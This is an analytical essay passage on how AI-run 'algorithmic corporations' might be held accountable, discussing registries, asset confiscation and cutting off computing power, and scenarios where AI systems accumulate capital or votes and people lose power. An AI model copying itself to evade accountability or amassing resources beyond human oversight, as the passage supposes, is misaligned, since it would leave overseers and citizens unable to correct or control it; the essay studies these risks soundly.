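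Acemoglu and Robinson's case for land reform assumes that the reform is hard to reverse. It can be, because the new owners live on the land and may fight to keep it. Shares are easier to take away because an official can cancel them by changing an entry in a database. Robots and solar panels that people kept at home would be harder to take than shares, as long as the manufacturer could not switch them off. They would make people less dependent on the elite without making the elite depend on the people, so they would do more to protect people's standard of living than to protect their right to vote.

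All these claims need an enforcer with its own reason to act. A pension fund or foreign investor that held the same shares as ordinary citizens would defend them to protect its own investment. Rivalry among owners might also help if one faction needed small shareholders' votes to defeat another. If ordinary citizens were the only people who benefited from a rule, they would have to rely on the vote or on their computing keys, for as long as the locks held.

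### When an AI system runs the company

So far, every owner in these bargains has been a person or an organization that people run. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own but AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The US states of Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize some organizations governed by software.

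The purpose of an A-corp is to make AI agents accountable. An AI agent can copy itself, work in a swarm and disappear, so a court may not be able to tell which system caused the damage or who was responsible. An A-corp could act only with a secure digital certificate, which a public registry would link to its human owners. If it broke the law, a court could confiscate its assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should influence an agent's behavior even if nobody knows what its goal is.

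In this respect, a state could control an A-corp more easily than it could control a human owner, because a person who loses a fortune can still organize a revolt, while an AI system can't do anything without computing power. Threatening to cut off that power works only if the system can't get it elsewhere, which is why Arbel and colleagues want to penalize businesses that deal with unregistered agents.

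A successful A-corp could become very rich, because it doesn't need to spend its income on food or housing. If AI-run companies started with 1 percent of a country's capital and reinvested enough to grow by 20 percent a year, while the rest grew by 2 percent, they would own half of the country's capital in about 28 years. Their human owners would also be richer on paper, and Arbel and colleagues note that an owner could take out the profits and close the company. This is a good safeguard as long as the owner understands what the company is doing.

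To the objection that A-corps would speed up people's loss of power, Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to someone with or without A-corps, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share the money. They also say that people would keep the vote and could ban AI from critical sectors. But part of the objection is that people might not keep an effective vote once nobody needed their work. A-corps would help a government find and tax AI property without making it answer to voters.

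Growiec and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which AI systems control the profits and use them to accumulate more machines. A consumption tax would then miss much of the economy, because the systems would be investing rather than consuming. People's incomes would be the same whether the profits went to AI systems or to foreigners. But a government can negotiate with another country about foreign investors, while nobody has negotiated a constitution with a party that can be copied or retrained during the negotiations.

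A-corps might support some of the limits on government that merchants and lenders once wanted. They would need reliable contracts and protection from arbitrary seizure, and Arbel and colleagues expect that A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop an AI that attacked the legal system. A-corps would have no similar reason to support schools, pensions or votes for people. Their promises might be more believable than a king's if outsiders could inspect the software that would carry them out, but whoever controlled the software could replace it after the deal.

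Hendrycks and colleagues oppose giving AI systems property or voting rights for now, because a company can copy a system in seconds, while a person takes decades to grow up. If every copy had a vote, an owner with a million chips could outvote a city within a day. Whoever trained the system would probably control those votes in practice, much as the three-fifths clause of 1787 benefited slaveholders.

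AI systems could affect how many votes a company has, even if they have no votes of their own. In the City of London, the capital's financial district, businesses appoint people to vote in local elections, and the number each business can appoint depends on how many people work for it there. A bank that replaced its staff with AI would lose most of its votes under the present rule, so it would have a reason to ask for votes to be based on something other than staff numbers.
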